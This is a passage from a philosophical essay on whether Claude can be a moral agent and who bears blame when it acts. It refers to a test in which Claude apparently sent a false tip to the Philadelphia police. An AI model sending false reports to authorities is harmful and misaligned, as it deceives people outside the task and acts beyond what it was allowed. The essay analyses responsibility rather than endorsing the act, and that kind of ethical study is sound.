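A will would not be enough to make Claude a moral agent, either. Chimpanzees may have wills, but nobody holds one morally responsible for biting a zookeeper. Blame also seems to require the ability to understand why an action is wrong and to act on that understanding. Similarly, whether we could owe Claude anything for its own sake may depend more on whether it can suffer than on whether it has a will.

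The claim that every intention comes from a person is little help in assigning blame. It implies that if anyone intended the false tip, a person did, but nobody at Anthropic intended to mislead the Philadelphia police. If people there deserve blame, it is for carelessly setting up or supervising the test.

The dispute matters most where responsibility depends on a state of mind. In many places, it is a crime to knowingly give the police false information. Anthropic's staff did not know about the tip when Claude sent it, so if Claude has no beliefs or intentions, nobody knowingly gave the police false information. If Claude does have them, one can at least ask whether it knew the tip was false and meant the police to believe it.
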